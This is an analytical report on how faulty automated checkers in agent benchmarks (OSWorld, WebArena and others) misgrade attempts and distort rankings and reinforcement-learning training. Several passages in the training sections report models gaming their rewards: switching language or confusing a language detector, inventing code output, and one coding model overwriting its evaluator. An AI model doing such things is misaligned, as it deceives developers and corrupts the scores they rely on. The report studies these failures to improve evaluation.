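Dong and colleagues started with 158 public attempts, all of which checkers had marked as failures. They spread the sample across benchmarks and agents, and used eight of the attempts to refine their labelling rules. Of the remaining 150, 57 came from three agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified and 93 from AgentRewardBench.

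Two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first labelled all 150 attempts from the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Without seeing the models' answers, two groups of people then labelled the 74 attempts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which the models agreed. A majority vote settled any disagreement between the two groups. The other 46 attempts kept the label that both models had given.

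Dong and colleagues classified 10.7% of the failures as false fails (95% interval: 6.7% to 16.6%) and 4.7% as broken tasks (2.3% to 9.3%). Together, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, and another 3.3% remained unclear. The paper gives intervals only for the totals, but the same method, Wilson's formula, can be used to calculate one for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Failures | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
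|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0–14% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% | 10–22% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same share of wrong verdicts, but for different reasons. WebArena's string matching rejected good answers. On AssistantBench, the agents ran into broken search engines and CAPTCHAs, so accepting more answers would not have helped. The intervals are too wide to rank the benchmarks by error rate, except that WorkArena's checkers probably make fewer errors than WebArena's.

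These intervals account for chance in which failures the researchers sampled, but not for differences between the people and models doing the labelling. On the 104 jointly reviewed attempts, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group 13.5% each, and the other human group 20.2%. This set includes every case on which the models disagreed, so it is probably harder than average. Even so, an auditor relying on one judge could have reported an error rate more than twice that of an auditor relying on another.

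When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model detected 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10. An audit based on text logs alone could therefore miss many false fails.

### Do the audits agree?

If agents truly succeeded on 30% of attempts, checkers with AgentRewardBench's recall would wrongly fail about 13 of every 100 attempts. They would fail 80 in total, so about 17% of their fail verdicts would be wrong. In the actual data, where the success rate was lower, 130 of 909 fail verdicts (14.3%) were wrong.

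The comparable figure from Dong and colleagues is 10.7%. Their 15.3% is very close to this one, but it includes broken tasks. Lù and colleagues' experts judged success by whether the agent had achieved the goal, so when a CAPTCHA blocked an attempt, a verdict of failure counted as correct.

This isn't independent confirmation, because 93 of the 150 failures came from AgentRewardBench, but the overlap lets us compare the two teams' judgments on the same set of attempts. If Lù and colleagues' rates for each benchmark held in the sample, those 93 failures would include about 13 false fails, whereas Dong and colleagues found eight. The gap could be due to chance or to Dong and colleagues reading the task requirements more strictly.

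On OSWorld-Verified, 14% of the failure verdicts in Dong and colleagues' sample were wrong, compared with about 21% for Cui and colleagues' stronger agent. The first sample had only 57 failures, so these figures are compatible too. Some difference is also expected, because better agents produce more correct attempts for the checkers to reject and fewer genuine failures. Cui and colleagues' two agents fit this pattern, since the stronger one had a larger share of wrong failure verdicts on the same tasks with the same checkers.

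The audits disagree more about false passes. Lù and colleagues' counts imply that 32 of 197 passes (16%) were wrong, while Cui and colleagues found no false passes on OSWorld-Verified. Differences between the benchmarks may explain part of this gap. WebArena alone accounts for 17 of the 32, and its text matching can accept a wrong answer that contains the right words, whereas many of OSWorld's checkers compare a file or setting. The people who reviewed OSWorld's passes may also have been more lenient.

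### How many tasks are faulty?

Epoch AI inspected OSWorld's tasks and checkers rather than a sample of verdicts. One reviewer examined all 361 tasks, and another checked a random sample. Epoch AI used the rate at which both agreed to estimate that about 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36, had serious errors. The reviewers used a version released after the major repairs of July 2025.

These 36 tasks may overlap only in part with the 34 false fails that Cui and colleagues found in a single run of the same benchmark. The errors Epoch AI found include lenient checkers, which can't cause a false fail, and wrong reference answers, which cause one only if an agent gets the right answer. The checker for a task that Epoch AI considered sound can also still reject an unusual but correct solution.

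Zhang and colleagues describe a much larger review, in which 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks because the tests could reject valid solutions. The screening eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the rest.

A test that could reject a valid solution does so only when an agent writes such a solution, so 61.1% is not the share of SWE-bench's verdicts that were wrong. It would also be unfair to conclude from these figures that OSWorld's checkers are six times better. SWE-bench's tests came from the code changes that originally fixed each problem, and were written to check that particular fix. The developers also screened those tasks before any repair, whereas Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after one.

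The SWE-bench screening is still a useful warning that many tests can look reasonable in use but fail a closer inspection. It did not remove every fault, since the later audit mentioned above found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that accepted wrong patches.

### Why do real attempts seldom expose lenient checkers?

Most errors found in these audits of real attempts were false fails, whereas Zhang and colleagues' constructed attempts mostly exposed checkers that accept wrong work. Both results can be right, because a constructed attempt can expose a gap in a checker that real attempts reveal only if an agent happens to encounter it.

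A near-miss falls close to the boundary that the checker is supposed to detect, but real failures are often much further from it. Of the 122 genuine failures that Dong and colleagues diagnosed, 36 were mainly due to agents repeating an action that had no effect. In another 20, the agent kept returning to the same unsuccessful plan. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. Even a very lenient checker would usually reject an attempt like that, because it produces almost nothing that could pass.

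These diagnoses leave out any wrong attempts that the checkers passed, since Dong and colleagues sampled only attempts that the checkers rejected. The counts from AgentRewardBench include both. Its experts judged 811 attempts wrong, and the checkers passed 32 of them, a false-pass rate of 3.9%. The checkers rejected 130 of the 295 correct attempts, or 44%. Correct attempts are easier to misjudge because a checker rejects any attempt that fails even one of its tests.

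The balance could change as agents improve. A capable agent is more likely to finish nearly all of a task and miss one requirement, so its failures look more like the constructed near-misses. The false-pass rate may therefore be higher for newer agents than the low rate in AgentRewardBench. Cui and colleagues' result is evidence against this, but it covers only one strong agent on one benchmark.

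### When do the errors change a ranking?

Wrong verdicts do not necessarily change which agent comes first. If every agent's reported score were two-thirds of its true success rate, all the scores would be too low but the order would stay the same. A ranking changes when the errors affect agents differently.

For each agent, let $p$ be its true success rate and $k$ the ratio of its reported rate to its true rate. Suppose agent 1 is better than agent 2, so $p_1 > p_2$. The checker will still rank agent 2 higher if $k_1 p_1 < k_2 p_2$, or

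$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} < \frac{k_2}{k_1}.$$

The better agent therefore drops below the other when its lead is smaller than the other agent's advantage in grading. Lù and colleagues' results show large differences in $k$:

| Agent | WebArena, experts | WebArena, checkers | $k$ | All benchmarks, experts | All benchmarks, checkers | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 0.56 | 33.0% | 20.4% | 0.62 |
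| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 0.61 | 31.3% | 16.3% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 22.3% | 19.5% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 0.82 | 17.0% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Llama 3.3 cannot read images and did not attempt VisualWebArena, so its overall figures are not directly comparable with the others.

On WebArena, the experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, but the checkers reversed the order. GPT-4o's true success rate was 1.27 times Qwen2.5-VL's, but Qwen2.5-VL's $k$ was 1.46 times GPT-4o's.

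This reversal is based on only 78 tasks per agent. The experts credited GPT-4o with 33 successes and Qwen2.5-VL with 26, while the checkers credited them with 20 and 23. Another set of 78 tasks could easily reverse either order. The experts' labels are also uncertain. The second expert disagreed on about a tenth of GPT-4o's WebArena attempts, which is roughly the gap between the two agents in the experts' counts.

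The evidence is stronger across all 300 test tasks. The experts credited GPT-4o with 94 successes and Qwen2.5-VL with 67, a gap of nine percentage points. That is about two and a half times its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, so GPT-4o was probably the better agent on tasks like these. The checkers put Qwen2.5-VL ahead by three points, or about one standard error. A reader of the official scores might have judged the two agents roughly equal and missed GPT-4o's substantial lead.

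The experts and the checkers also ranked agents differently on VisualWebArena, where the experts put GPT-4o ahead of Claude, 35.9% to 28.3%, but the checkers put Claude ahead, 23.9% to 17.4%. On WorkArena++, the experts had Claude and GPT-4o tied for first at 18.4%, with Qwen2.5-VL at 13.8%, but the checkers placed Qwen2.5-VL first.

Lù and colleagues do not explain why GPT-4o lost so much more than Qwen2.5-VL. Their breakdown of precision and recall by agent doesn't help, because the tables for at least two agents repeat the figures for all agents combined. Answer style is one possible cause, since an agent that answers in full sentences will fail an exact match more often than one that gives only a name, even if both know the answer.

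Agents can also differ in how they work on a desktop. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30%, typed commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. A checker that recognises only changes made through the menus would penalise an agent that prefers commands. This happened to one agent that used commands to change Chrome's language to Korean. Nobody in these audits measured how much such habits affect an agent's $k$.

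AgentRewardBench shows that wrong verdicts can reverse rankings, but its agents are old, and the other audits offer little evidence about current rankings. The 33-point gap between the official scores of Cui and colleagues' two agents was too large for the false fails to change their order. Dong and colleagues did not sample successes, so they could not compare true success rates.

### What do faulty tasks do to high scores?

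As agents improve, the share of their failures that are wrong rises even if the checkers stay the same. Suppose a checker never gives a false pass and has recall $r$. An agent with a true success rate of $p$ then gets a reported score of $rp$, and the wrong share of its failures is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-rp}.$$

The table uses a recall of 85.6%, the value implied by Cui and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

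| True success rate | Reported score | Share of failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.7% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 42.8% | 12.6% |
| 65% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| 80% | 68.5% | 36.5% |
| 95% | 81.3% | 73.2% |

At a true success rate of 95%, nearly three-quarters of the recorded failures would be tasks the agent had completed correctly. A developer who studied those failures to find the agent's weaknesses would mostly find errors in the checkers. Actual scores can exceed the values in this table if the benchmark's maintainers repair the checkers, or if agents learn what they accept.

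An error rate of 10% among tasks doesn't set an exact ceiling of 90%. If every faulty task were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 90%. If every faulty task had a checker that accepted anything, the same agent would score 100%. OSWorld has both kinds of error, so a perfect agent's score would fall somewhere between these limits. In general, if a share $e$ of tasks is faulty, and an agent passes a share $s$ of the sound tasks and $c$ of the faulty ones, its score is

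$$(1-e)s + ec.$$

Near the top of the ranking, differences in $c$ can outweigh differences in $s$. Suppose 36 of OSWorld's 361 tasks are faulty. Agent 1 passes 315 of the 325 sound tasks and 10 of the faulty ones, while agent 2 passes 309 and 17. Agent 2 then ranks higher, with 90.3% to agent 1's 90.0%, even though agent 1 passes six more sound tasks.

Human performance is not a clear ceiling either. Xie and colleagues report that people completed 72.36% of the original OSWorld tasks. Epoch AI assumes they failed the rest because of a mixture of unclear instructions, low motivation and invalid tasks, some of which the maintainers have since fixed. An agent that scores 80% on the repaired tasks is therefore not necessarily better than people at using a computer.

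Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. Epoch AI found that the maintainers changed about another 10% of the task instructions after the July 2025 repair. If two agents ran on different versions and scored a few points apart, the revisions alone could explain the gap.

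## What happens when a faulty checker selects attempts or trains an agent?

Besides scoring agents with checkers, developers use them to select attempts and train agents. An agent can retry a task until the checker accepts an attempt, which the developer then uses or adds to the training examples. In reinforcement learning, the verdict is a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A wrong verdict therefore affects which attempts the developer keeps or how the agent behaves after training.

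### Retrying until the checker accepts

Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, $t$ the checker's recall and $f$ its false-pass rate, and suppose these stay the same for every attempt. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability $pt$, and wrong but accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. The chance that an attempt is accepted, which ends the search, is therefore $q = pt + (1-p)f$.

The agent reaches try $k$ only if the checker rejected the first $k-1$ attempts, so the search ends with a correct attempt at try $k$ with probability $(1-q)^{k-1}pt$. Adding this up over every $k$ gives the share of accepted attempts that are correct:

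$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

The expected number of tries is $1/q$, or

$$\frac{1}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

The table uses an agent that is right 30% of the time. A recall of 0.56 is about what Lù and colleagues measured for web checkers.

| Recall $t$ | False-pass rate $f$ | Accepted attempts that are correct | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 88.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.56 | 0.05 | 82.8% | 4.9 |
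| 0.56 | 0.025 | 90.6% | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 3.7 |
| 0.56 | 0 | 100% | 6.0 |

If the checker never passes wrong work, every accepted attempt is correct. Low recall then only means that more tries are needed, as long as recall is above zero. If the checker sometimes passes wrong work, the odds that an accepted attempt is correct are $\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{t}{f}$, where $p$ is the share of all attempts that are correct, $t$ is the recall (the share of correct attempts that pass), and $f$ is the false-pass rate (the share of wrong attempts that pass). Halving the false-pass rate therefore improves these odds as much as doubling the recall.

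These figures are too optimistic when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds on half the tasks with probability $p = 0.6$ and can't do the other half at all, so $p = 0$. The average is still 0.3, and with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, 88.5% of the attempts accepted on the first try are correct. If the agent keeps retrying until the checker accepts an attempt, every task eventually has an accepted attempt. About 96% of those on the easy tasks are correct, but none on the hard ones are, so the overall share falls to 48%.

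Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false passes limit what retrying can achieve, however much computing power a developer uses. They had models write many solutions to short programming problems, kept those that passed the benchmarks' original tests, and ran these through much larger sets of tests to find false passes. Weaker models had a larger share of false passes, so some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

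Stroebl and colleagues also counted a correct solution as a gain of 1 and a false pass as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. When the loss was above 0, the best limit on tries was often below 10, even though the tries themselves carried no penalty. For a weak model and a large loss, the best limit was zero. This fits the example of easy and hard tasks, because a task that remains unsolved after several tries is probably hard, and the next attempt that passes is more likely to be wrong.

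*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) later refined the limit by studying checkers that give a score, where the developer sets the threshold for a pass. Dorner et al. proved that accuracy depends on how recall and the false-pass rate change together as that threshold moves. They also found that one generally cannot predict results with many tries from results with a few. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) added another factor, how well the model's attempts cover the correct answers.

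Stroebl and colleagues consider false fails "less of a problem", since the agent can keep trying until a correct attempt passes. They concede that a checker could reject every correct solution to a task, but doubt that this happens in practice. It does happen with hand-written checkers. For example, the OSWorld checker that requires exactly three pieces of text rejects any ordinary list of the five addresses the user asked for. On such a task $t = 0$, so any attempt that eventually passes is wrong.

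### When the verdict is the reward

In a common form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times and the checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Attempts with above-average rewards become more likely. If every attempt gets the same verdict, the agent learns nothing from that task.

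The average reward is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt:

$$pt + (1-p)f = f + (t-f)p.$$

The first $f$ is the same however good the agent is, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it. The difference $t - f$, the amount by which correct work earns more than wrong work on average, guides training. With $f = 0.05$, an agent that raises its true success rate by 10 percentage points raises its average reward by 8.5 points if recall is 0.9, but by only 5.1 points if recall is 0.56. The lower recall weakens the training signal, but the signal still favors correct work. It disappears if $t = f$ and reverses if $t < f$.

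Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* what this implies over a whole training run. In their model, any checker with $t > f$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, but training takes about twice as long if $t - f$ is 0.5. When they trained a language model on Python tasks and flipped rewards at random, the model improved when $t > f$ and got worse when $t < f$, as predicted.

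Real training runs are finite, so checker errors can still lower the final score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at $t - f = 0.3$, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails, 14.6 when most were false passes, and 20.8 without errors. The effect of random errors on other models varies widely. In one study in the survey, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark after the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

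### When the verdict depends on the route

The formula assumes that every correct attempt has the same chance of passing. This is rarely true of hand-written checkers, which tend to consistently accept some kinds of correct result and reject others.

Suppose an agent can complete a task correctly through the menus or with typed commands, but the checker accepts only the menu route. At first, 10% of the agent's attempts succeed through the menus, 40% succeed with commands, and 50% fail. In a simplified model of training, each round doubles the weight of the accepted route, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

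| Round | Menus (accepted) | Commands (rejected) | Wrong (rejected) | True success | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 38.5% | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 6 | 87.7% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 93.2% | 94.1% |

The agent improves, but it also stops using commands, which were its best method at the start. Its reported score rises by 78 percentage points, while its true success rate rises by 43. Although nobody has repaired the checker, its recall rises from 20% to 94%. An audit of the trained agent's attempts would therefore find few false fails and could miss the fault that shaped the agent's behaviour.

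Training with a perfect checker can also narrow an agent's behaviour. In Rad and colleagues' model, correct rewards make the most common correct route crowd out the others, so with a perfect checker this agent would probably have ended up using commands. The faulty checker changes which route the agent settles on, and that route may suit users less well. For example, an agent trained on OSWorld's car-rental task could learn to book for noon whenever a user gives no time.

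Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors of this kind in real training runs. They trained two small models, Qwen and OLMo, to add and subtract decimal numbers, which a program can mark exactly, and then introduced errors into the reward. In one run, the altered checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so almost all correct answers failed at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models improved at arithmetic, but later than with correct rewards.

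False passes did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, it passed nearly everything by about step 50, and the models stopped improving well below their usual accuracy. Rewarding a particular word could be worse. Gupta and Joshi report that rewarding any answer containing "python" cut accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct rewards, while rewarding "Certainly" left it at 64.3%. The models learned the habits that went with each word, so those rewarded for "Certainly" still wrote ordinary working after it, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code and invented its output.

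The false-pass rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, so that it passed only those that were too high or only those that were too low. Fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the reward now pushed them in one direction.

A rare shortcut can also displace correct work under the simplified training rule. Suppose an agent is correct in 30% of attempts, and the checker accepts correct work 90% of the time. In another 1% of attempts, the agent takes a wrong shortcut that always passes. The false-pass rate is only 1.4%, so $t - f$ is still high, at 0.89. But the shortcut receives an average reward of 1, and correct work receives 0.9. If each round multiplies a behaviour's weight by 2 to the power of its average reward, the shortcut is as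 common as correct work after about 50 rounds. The reported score is then 95%, while the true success rate is about 50% and falling.

Some false passes have little effect because the agent does not learn to produce them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong solutions through. According to Gupta and Joshi, the false passes inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tasks by only 0.20, and they did not become more common over 800 steps. The danger is greater when an agent can interfere with its own grading. In another study in the survey, a coding model that could overwrite its evaluator eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of problems. A desktop agent that can't edit the checker can often still edit the files that the getter reads.

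### Does a more accurate reward train a better computer-use agent?

In one of the few relevant experiments on desktop tasks, Cui and colleagues trained the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 6,000 generated tasks, with 16 attempts at each. They compared several model judges as the source of the reward, including their own system, VAGEN, which can look through the agent's screenshots and inspect the computer before giving a verdict. They then tested each trained agent on OSWorld-Verified.

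Training with VAGEN as the judge raised the agent's success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, while training with ProRe, the next best judge, raised it to 30.5%. OSWorld's checkers did not provide the rewards, so the agent cannot have made these gains by learning during training what those checkers accept.

The order of the two judges fits the reward formula. If about 30% of the untrained agent's OSWorld attempts were correct, Cui and colleagues' human review implies a $t - f$ of about 0.85 for VAGEN and 0.73 for ProRe. But the two trained agents differ by only about 14 of 361 tasks, which chance could explain. The experiment also included no agent trained on hand-written checkers, so it does not show whether replacing them with a judge would help.

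A more accurate checker does not always train a much better model. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths checker that was far more accurate than a standard one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. They also found no training studies of checkers for agents. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, mostly on maths. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well several model judges graded office work, but did not test whether the more accurate judges trained better agents.

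### Do false fails merely waste data?

The retry formula supports the view that they do, at least when $f = 0$. The arithmetic experiment supports it too, because the models recovered even from a checker that rejected nearly all their correct answers. If false fails occur at random, a developer can make up for many of them with more attempts and longer training.

In practice, a faulty checker can leave an agent performing worse even at the end of training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a maths checker that often rejected correct answers because of their format or notation. A model trained with this checker scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a second, small model was used to recover correct answers the checker had rejected. More training may not help on tasks where the checker rejects every correct attempt, because the agent is never rewarded for doing them correctly.

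The recovery in the arithmetic experiment also had a drawback that went unmeasured. Egashira and colleagues checked only whether the number was right, so an answer in Chinese counted as a full success, though an English-speaking user would disagree. Similarly, a desktop agent could stop using commands and keep a high success rate, then fail on a computer where the menus are different or missing.

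False fails from hand-written checkers often depend on how the agent did the task or presented the result, so they are likely to narrow the agent's behaviour as well as waste data. The studies here do not measure how much they narrow the behaviour of desktop agents. A developer can check for narrowing by having people judge attempts from before and after training, and counting how often the agent succeeds by each route.

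## What does it take to repair hand-written checkers and keep them right?

A faulty checker can distort scores and steer training, so fixing it is worth considerable work. The amount of work required is clearest from OSWorld and WebArena, whose checkers underwent large repairs in 2025, and from OSWorld 2.0, whose developers tried to catch the same faults before release.

### OSWorld-Verified: 300 reports after 400 hours of checks

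OSWorld underwent 400 hours of checks before its release in April 2024 and hundreds more hours of maintenance. Organisations that used the benchmark, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, still reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab had about ten people work on them for about two months and released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. The lab concluded that reliable grading takes more labour than it had imagined.

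Many of the repairs made comparisons less exact. For images in PDF files, the team used perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar short codes. Spreadsheet checkers now ignore formatting that doesn't affect the content, such as a dollar sign, and colour checks accept a range of shades. For some tasks with several valid results, the team added more reference answers.

Other repairs changed how a checker combines its results. The e-book checker originally multiplied its component scores, and the team changed it to average them. If a book gets three components right and one wrong, the product is 0 and the average is 0.75. The average is fairer to an agent that made a small slip, but it gives the same 0.75 to an agent whose one error makes the book useless.

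For web tasks, the team replaced some checks of a page's HTML structure with checks of its URL, and added a function that accepts approximate matches. A URL can stay the same through a redesign, but it reveals less about what the page shows, and it can also change, as Apple's did.

Proxies helped with sites that blocked agents as bots. When a site was too heavily protected, the team moved the task to another site, for example from the ticket seller SeatGeek to Ticketek. It also extended booking periods from four months to eight or more so dates would remain available. These repairs can stop working, because the new site may start blocking agents too.

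### Comparing scores before and after a repair

XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checkers, and edited instructions only when it had to, to keep scores comparable. But Epoch AI reports that the July update changed most of the instructions, and that the maintainers have since changed another 10%. The accounts may differ because even a small clarification, such as a file path, counts as a changed instruction.

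Epoch AI calls such continuing edits highly unusual for a benchmark that is not meant to be "live", because fixing broken tasks can look like progress by the agents. It also notes that the name "Verified" has not been widely adopted. Recent reports often use only the name "OSWorld", so a reader may not know which version an agent attempted.

Leaving the errors in place also causes problems. XLANG Lab found that people who discovered a fault had little reason to report it, and that some users changed the tasks in their own copies, in some cases to get higher scores. The lab now offers to run agents itself for a verified leaderboard, or to accept records from institutions it trusts. Its cloud setup runs up to 50 environments at once and finishes in minutes, down from over ten hours. Verification makes scores easier to compare, but it means more work for the maintainers.

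### WebArena Verified: structured answers and recorded traffic

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks. It corrected checkers that did not fit their tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring matching with comparisons suited to each type of data. The software company ServiceNow publishes the repaired benchmark.

The original benchmark accepted a plain string as an answer. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent must now return a structured record in the JSON format with four fields:

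| Field | What the agent must supply |
|---|---|
| `task_type` | RETRIEVE, MUTATE (change something) or NAVIGATE |
| `status` | SUCCESS, or an error code such as NOT_FOUND_ERROR or PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR |
| `retrieved_data` | A list of results for a retrieval task, otherwise empty |
| `error_details` | Empty after a success, otherwise what failed and why |

One task asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. An agent may write the months as "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The checker converts the months to full lower-case names before comparing them with the expected values, and it has similar conversions for dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates. The answer has its own field, so the checker no longer has to find it in a full sentence. An agent also can't pass by listing every possible answer, because the extra items make the list wrong.

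The format also prevents some false passes. Suppose the agent has to find a value on a page but only opens the page and stops. WebArena could pass this attempt if its checker tested only the page's address. The new checker also requires the agent to report a retrieval.

However, the labels can also make a checker fail correct work in a new way. In another task, "Open my todos page", an agent that opens the page and also lists the items might label the task a retrieval, and the checker would fail it even though the right page is open. ServiceNow argues that the label shows whether the agent understood the task. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means the score partly measures whether the agent can classify its own work.

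To grade navigation and changes to a site, the checker reads a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website. Each entry includes the address, the type of request and the server's response code. The checker therefore doesn't have to search the page for elements that a redesign could move. The recording also lets maintainers regrade an old attempt after they repair a checker, without running the agent or the website again.

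El hattami and colleagues say they verify "backend state", the site's stored data, for tasks that change something. According to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* notes, the benchmark does this through the recorded traffic, which is less direct than querying the database. A server can return a success code with a page that reports an error, so the checker has to find a request that reliably shows the change took place.

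### When the repair changes the task

Some WebArena instructions were too vague for any exact comparison. One asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. The new version asks for each airport's name, state and postcode, so the agent no longer has to give a street. ServiceNow illustrates the old confusion with an agent that gave a long address for Buffalo's airport. But that agent also said there was only one such airport, while ServiceNow's sample answer lists two, so a format rule alone would not have made its answer correct.

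Another repair changed the skill that the task tests. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes a task that originally asked for the main criticisms of a product and the relevant sentences. The agent must now list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can grade this exactly, but the agent no longer has to recognise a criticism. It can ignore a complaint in a three-star review, and it must include a low-rated review even if the title contains no criticism.

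These changes make the verdicts easier to trust, but a higher score on the repaired benchmark does not show that an agent has improved at the original tasks.

### What does an 11% reduction in false fails mean?

El hattami and colleagues report in their abstract that the repair cut false fails by about 11% for the one baseline agent they evaluated. They don't specify there what the percentage is a share of, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on this. The table applies three possible meanings to the 310 WebArena attempts in Lù and colleagues' audit, where the original checkers rejected 55 of the 119 correct attempts.

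| What falls by 11% | False fails left, from 55 | Recall, from 54% |
|---|---|---|
| The number of false fails | 49 | 59% |
| The share of correct attempts rejected, in percentage points | 42 | 65% |
| The share of all attempts wrongly rejected, in percentage points | 21 | 82% |

"Reduces by 11%" ordinarily means the first, which would be a modest gain for an audit of every task. The baseline agent may also have started with a different error rate from the agents in Lù and colleagues' study. Some of the improvement could come from telling the agent exactly how to format its answer, which would have helped with the old checkers too.

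### OSWorld 2.0: checking for both kinds of error before release

XLANG Lab built 31 websites for OSWorld 2.0 so that outside redesigns and bot detection could not break the tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 tasks with an average of 27.25 checkpoints each. Mengqi Yuan, who co-led the project, explained in a talk published by Snorkel AI, a supporter of the benchmark, that each checkpoint is weighted by its importance and difficulty. Entering a name correctly may carry little weight, while the fact on which the whole task depends carries much more.

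The checkpoints apply only to the final state, in no fixed order. If $c_i$ is 1 when checkpoint $i$ passes and 0 when it fails, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, then

$$\text{partial score} = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad \text{strict score} = \prod_i c_i.$$

The strict score, which Epoch AI uses in its chart of results, is 1 only if every checkpoint passes, so it is very sensitive to small errors in the checks. Suppose each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejects correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others. A fully correct attempt then loses about 1% of its partial score on average, but its chance of a strict pass is only $0.99^{27}$, or 76%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but a long checklist still needs more accurate checks than a short one.

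Each task went through three stages of review. First, a coding agent wrote tests for the scoring rules and the expected solutions. Two people then independently completed the task and checked whether the instruction was clear and the checkpoints covered the main work. Finally, several strong agents attempted the task, and the team searched their trajectories for solutions the task's author had not foreseen.

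The team ran separate audits for false passes and false fails. To find false passes, people reviewed the scoring rules and the agents' attempts, and coding agents wrote adversarial tests designed to earn credit without doing the work. For example, a checker for the shortest walking route might test only the places along the way and accept a driving route. To find false fails, the team looked for correct work that lost points over harmless details such as formatting. If the range of valid results was limited, the team loosened the check or asked a model judge a narrow question. Otherwise, it tightened the instruction or removed the task.

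Removing hard-to-grade tasks improves the remaining verdicts but leaves out some of the open-ended work people do on computers.

Even after these audits, some failures remained hard to explain. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in 432 attempts by four agents, and people then verified the labels. In 168 attempts (39%), the failure plausibly involved a mismatch between the visible or intended state and the state recorded by the environment or scoring process. This is not a false-fail rate, because the label covers expired sessions and missing files as well as scoring faults, and many of these attempts also contained the agent's own mistakes. The figure does show that it is often hard to assign fault on tasks this long.

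### Scale AI's criticism of two tasks

In *Who Grades the Graders?* (September 2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues criticised two OSWorld 2.0 checkers. They work with Scale AI, which sells training data and grading, and their article promotes the company's own mix of programs and model judges.

In task 010, the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys in a mailbox and compile a checklist from ten files. Shi and colleagues report that the checker compares the result with one reference file and returns only 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scored 0 on this task, while two weaker models scored 1.

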